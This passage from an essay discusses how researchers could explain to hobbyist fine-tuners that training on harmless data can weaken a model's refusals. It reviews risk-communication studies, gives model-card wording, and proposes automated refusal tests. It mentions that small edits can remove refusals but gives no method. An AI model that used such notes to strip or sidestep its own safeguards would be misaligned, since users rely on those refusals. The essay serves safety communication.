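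The programmer should still test the finished helper after an early check, particularly because her users are children. The early check can't detect a fault that comes from the storytelling model or show how the helper behaves with its own prompt and filters.

The people who make quantized copies could also help a great deal, because so few of them handle so many models. The busiest account in Sokhansanj's data hosts 18.5% of the repositories, so persuading one person to add an automatic test would cover a large number of models. But that person would be testing well over a thousand models, mostly made by others, apparently as a volunteer. The German fine-tuner needs to test only one model, but she has little to gain from it, because a failure would hurt strangers using software she has never heard of.

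## How researchers can explain alignment to hobbyists

The German fine-tuner could learn that training on harmless examples can weaken refusals, believe it, and still publish her model without testing it. An explanation helps her model's users only if it changes what she does.

The general evidence on whether knowledge changes behaviour is discouraging. In *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) reviewed meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) from several fields and ranked the personal characteristics that a campaign can target by how much behaviour changed as a result. Knowledge came last, below general skills and general attitudes, while beliefs and emotions ranked higher still. Granados Samayoa told the Annenberg School for Communication that before people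 act on a belief, "there are a lot of intervening processes that have to line up".

A closer comparison is the training many employers give staff to recognise phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords or install harmful software. Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that in an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 hospital employees in San Diego, training cut phishing failures by only 1.7%. Rozema and Davis (2025) also found training ineffective, and click rates rose from 7.0% to 15.0% as the fake emails became harder to spot. They advise organisations to expect little from training and to emphasise technical controls. But explaining the problem to a fine-tuner may work better, because nobody is trying to deceive her the way phishers try to deceive employees.

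Behaviour can also change without a measurable gain in knowledge. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* (2017) describes a study of a video that taught young women about sexually transmitted disease. Women who saw the video didn't learn significantly more than women who got a book or brochure, but six months later, clinical tests found these diseases twice as often in the women who hadn't seen it. A quiz alone would have missed this difference, so researchers who write for hobbyists should also measure what their readers do.

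### The mental-models method

The makers of that video used the mental-models method, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) argue in *Our Mental Models Approach* that a message should tell people what they need to know but don't yet. Communicators often just ask technical experts what the public ought to hear, and may blame the audience when the message fails.

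In Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff describe five steps:

1. Ask members of the audience about their goals and options, and ask scientists what they know that bears on the decision.
2. Draw the experts' account as an influence diagram. An arrow from one factor to another means that knowing the first should change a prediction of the second.
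3. Interview members of the audience with open questions, and note the words they use.
4. Compare the two accounts and look for gaps in both.
5. Write for the gaps, test the draft on readers and revise it.

The original version, in *Risk Communication*, also has a questionnaire after the interviews, which shows how common each belief is.

The interviews often turn up surprises. Radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, is an easy problem to fix, but people in one study assumed that it contaminated a home for years, as toxic waste would. In Kenya, researchers studied why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip that makes poultry safer to eat. They found customers were afraid of the chemicals, which the experts hadn't known.

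The 2017 review found over 100 papers that used the method, but in only 12 had researchers gone on to write and test a message. All 12 reported some benefit, usually better knowledge. Only five said they had assigned people to groups at random, and researchers often wrote both the message and the questions that tested it. A later experiment gives a reason not to rely on those questions. In *Testing a new communication about food risk and benefit*, White, Boase and colleagues questioned 231 people a week after the experiment. Those who had seen the message built with this method still knew more than the others, but their attitudes and intentions were no different.

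### Interviewing fine-tuners

For fine-tuners, the decision could be what to test before publishing a model. In the experts' diagram, arrows would lead from the starting model, the learning rate, and the style and content of the training examples to the new model's refusal rate. Another would lead from the refusal rate to harmful answers in a finished application, which also depend on the application's system prompt and filters. Someone who believes that a model learns only the content of its training examples would draw only one arrow to the refusal rate, from that content.

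An interviewer could find out which arrows a hobbyist has by asking questions like these:

1. "Tell me about the last model you published. What did you expect the training to change, and what did you expect to stay the same?"
2. "How did you decide that it was ready to share?"
3. "Suppose a user reports that your model answered a dangerous request that the original refuses. What do you think happened?"

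The first question lets people describe their theory without hearing the researcher's. The second is about what they did, which may not match what they believe. The third is about the cause, and the reply may also reveal whether they see the answer as a fault. "Did you know that fine-tuning can weaken refusals?" would be a bad question because it gives away the answer.

Some fine-tuners may resemble the people in the radon study. If they think weakened refusals are hard to repair, they have little reason to test for them, and they would benefit from hearing that a few safety examples restored refusals in one experiment. Others may resemble the Kenyan customers and avoid safety examples because they expect the model to start refusing harmless requests. Some safety training does have this effect, so their fear is reasonable, and an explanation that left this out would give them no reason to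 change their minds.

To test a draft, the researcher asks a few hobbyists to read it and say whatever comes into their heads. A larger trial could then check whether readers include a refusal test with the next model they publish. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance, is about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

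where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who publish a test without and with the explanation. If the explanation raised the share from 10% to 20%, each group would need 196 people. At the 7% response rate that Ajibode and colleagues got from people on Hugging Face, recruiting both groups would take about 5,600 invitations. This is a lot of email, but the site is large enough.

Nobody appears to have studied how to explain alignment to hobbyist fine-tuners. The relevant experiments on how to word an explanation and who should give it tested other people.

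### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how a short video affects what people believe about language models. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI or computing to one of four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

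The average rating was 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 in the other three groups. The companion video raised ratings for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, from 4.47 to 5.00, and for emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15. It made no difference to ratings for physiological capacities, such as feeling tired. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had drawn their own conclusions about the others.

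The machine video didn't detectably lower the ratings compared with no video, so telling people that a model is a machine may do little to correct the belief that it has a mind. People who watched a video were also more confident in their ratings than those who watched none (4.95 against 4.47), although the videos contradicted one another. A hobbyist may therefore feel surer after reading an explanation without having understood it.

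Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a practical task. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One contradictory answer stated that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is banned.

The companion video again raised belief in mental capacities, but the videos made no significant difference to how often people agreed with Theta. Agreement ranged from 74.4% in the tool group to 76.6% in the companion group. The machine video did seem to make people more careful about contradictions. Its viewers accepted 87.3% of the consistent answers and 57.1% of the inconsistent ones, a wider gap than in the other groups. The averages across all four groups were 85.2% and 62.3%.

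A plain description of the mechanism may therefore be useful to a hobbyist who trusts a model's account of its own training, even if it doesn't change their views about the model's mind. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from a single interaction in an experiment whose main result was negative, and Chen and colleagues measured only the immediate effects of one video.

### Stating a mistake in order to correct it

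Researchers can also write a refutation text, in which they state a mistaken belief, say that it is wrong, and then give the correct account, usually with reasons. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies with 10,265 participants. The studies compared refutation texts with other texts on the same scientific content, so they mostly tested the effect of the text's form.

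They measured each effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score with refutation − average score without) / standard deviation

For accurate beliefs, g was 0.37. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical reader of a refutation text would score higher than about 64% of people who read the other text. The effect was fairly dependable, since none of the 26 factors the researchers examined clearly strengthened or weakened it. For attitudes, g was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but only seven studies measured them.

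A refutation of the belief about training data might read:

> Training a model on harmless examples can make it refuse dangerous requests less often. The training changes weights that the model also uses when it refuses, and in one experiment 100 harmless examples were enough to weaken refusals badly. You can check for this before you publish by giving the old and new models the same dangerous requests and comparing the answers.

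The second sentence is milder than it would be in a textbook refutation, because some models are about as safe after such training as they were before. Many folk theories about alignment are partly right, so calling them simply false would be inaccurate, and a hobbyist with a counterexample could easily dismiss the claim.

Refutation works best on single claims. It may change someone's mind about whether training on recipes can weaken refusals, but not their overall view of what training does. Its effect on skilled readers is harder to predict. Danielson and colleagues note that people with more background knowledge hold fewer misconceptions but should be more committed to the ones they have. But *Refutations in science texts lead to hypercorrection of misconceptions* (van Loon, Dunlosky and colleagues, 2015) found that refutations were especially good at correcting mistakes that readers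 had held confidently.

### Experts, peers and stories

Wash and Cooper, in *Who Provides Phishing Training* (2018), tested whether it matters who gives an explanation. They sent four fake phishing emails to 1,945 staff at Michigan State University over six weeks. Anyone who clicked a link saw one of five web pages. Two gave facts and advice, two told a story about someone who had fallen for a similar email, and the fifth had no training. The advice and the story each came either from "Dr. Rick Wash, a computer security expert" or from an unnamed fellow employee. The researchers chose texts that taught the same main lessons.

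The table shows how many people clicked on a later email after seeing each page.

| Content | From an expert | From a fellow employee |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and advice | 18% (14 of 76) | 25% (22 of 87) |
| Story | 34% (30 of 88) | 24% (21 of 89) |
| No training | 23% (19 of 81) | |

In Wash and Cooper's study, advice worked best when it came from an expert and an expert's story was worse than nothing, but the differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.2) because only 421 people clicked early enough to count. Wash and Cooper recommend expert advice based on these results. The study also used just one story, a first-person confession ("Stupid me, I should have known that it was a trick") that may have sounded odd from a security expert.

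*Tell Me A Story* reports a more favourable experiment, in which people given story-based phishing training detected phishing better than people given an existing course without stories. It is too early to tell researchers to avoid stories or leave them to hobbyists. A sensible compromise is for researchers to give the facts and for a hobbyist to describe what happened when they tested their own model, so that neither has to pretend to be someone else.

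### The objection that hobbyists don't lack facts

Critics could say that any plan to explain alignment to hobbyists relies on the deficit model, the assumption that people disagree with experts because they don't know enough. Members of r/LocalLLaMA improved on a method from Meta's researchers within days, so they can hardly be called ignorant. Many of them distrust safety rules because they think the rules protect large companies, and a leaflet about weights won't change that. The refutation studies partly support the critics, because the refutations changed beliefs much more than attitudes.

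Skilled people can still be wrong about side effects they have never had a reason to look for, and many would want to know about them. Unlike the deficit model, the mental-models method treats the experts' account as incomplete. The article in Issues in Science and Technology criticises scientists for blaming the public.

This reply is only partly convincing. As the 2017 review notes, researchers who use the method assume that the experts' account is technically more accurate than the public's. That is a safe assumption about radon, but researchers still disagree about when and why fine-tuning makes a model less safe. If they present a disputed result as settled, a hobbyist may run the experiment, get a different answer and trust them less. Researchers would do better to publish their code and test requests, and to report results that support the hobbyists' views, such as evidence that some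 models refuse to write harmless fiction.

Researchers also need to decide what they want an explanation to achieve. According to the same article, risk communication should inform decisions without manipulating them. By that standard, an explanation has succeeded if a hobbyist understands the side effects of removing refusals, removes the refusals anyway and describes the result honestly. A researcher who wants fewer uncensored models would call the same outcome a failure. Either aim is defensible, but hobbyists who discover that a researcher hid an aim have good reason to doubt the facts the researcher gave them.

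### Where to put the explanation

| Channel | When hobbyists see it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Rarely, or through somebody's summary | Others can check the full method | Seldom covers the model they are using |
| Model card | When they choose a model | Reaches people who will build on it | Has no results unless somebody ran a test |
| Warning in a fine-tuning tool | Just before or after training | Comes when they can still act | Easy to dismiss |
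| Default test in a fine-tuning tool | After training | Works even if nobody reads an explanation | Covers only the requests on its list |
| Forum discussion | When a claim or a problem interests them | Members can argue back and run their own tests | Arguing may harden a mistaken belief |

A default test looks most promising for the German fine-tuner, because it removes most of the effort that keeps her from testing. The tool would run her 100-request comparison automatically and put both models' rates of harmful answers in a draft model card, where they would stay unless she deleted them. Since a refusal usually shows in the first few words, the tool could pause each answer after its opening and complete only those that don't begin with a refusal. If each opening takes two seconds, checking all 200 would take about seven minutes instead of over an hour.

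Such a test has drawbacks. Someone who wants to remove refusals could use it to measure their success. It would also miss preferences inherited from another model and hostile answers to ordinary questions. Hobbyists should be able to read and change the list of requests, because some will reasonably object if it treats a request for a political poem as dangerous, as Sokhansanj's list did.

The evidence for warnings is mixed. Wash and Cooper describe experiments in which training worked better when people saw it right after clicking on a fake email than when they could read it at their leisure. Such training cut click rates from 40–50% to about 20% in two organisations, but a better-controlled study found no improvement. A warning would probably be more persuasive if it included the new model's test result.

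Forums suit explanations that people can check. A post can include a short test script and ask members to run it on their own models and share the results. A thread that instead asks members to defend their views encourages them to think of new arguments for those views. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that corrections were less effective when people had come up with their own reasons for a false belief. Members' stories about their tests may also reach people who would never open a paper. *Replication* (2022), a survey of 299 people, confirmed that some features of a story about computer security make people more likely to learn from it and retell it.

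### Rewording two common phrases

"This model has a safety layer" suggests that safety is a separate part somebody could take out. It would be better to write, "Its developers trained this model to refuse many harmful requests. The app also has a separate filter." This follows Lin's advice to document the aims of fine-tuning separately from any filters, and it lets people who download the weights see that they won't get the app's filter. The new wording is longer, and it omits the one thing the old phrase gets right, that people can often remove refusals with a small edit. Hobbyists have seen such edits work, so the writer should add, "Small edits can remove most refusals, but they may change other behaviour too."

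"Trained on harmless data" is true of many models, but readers can easily take it to mean that the model is harmless. The maker could instead write, "The training data contained no harmful requests or answers. I haven't tested whether the model still refuses harmful requests." The first sentence describes only the data, and the second shows the next person what to check. But the maker now seems more careless than someone who did no more testing and kept the old phrase. Many people would leave out the second sentence for that reason, unless everyone had to state on the upload form whether they had tested for refusals.
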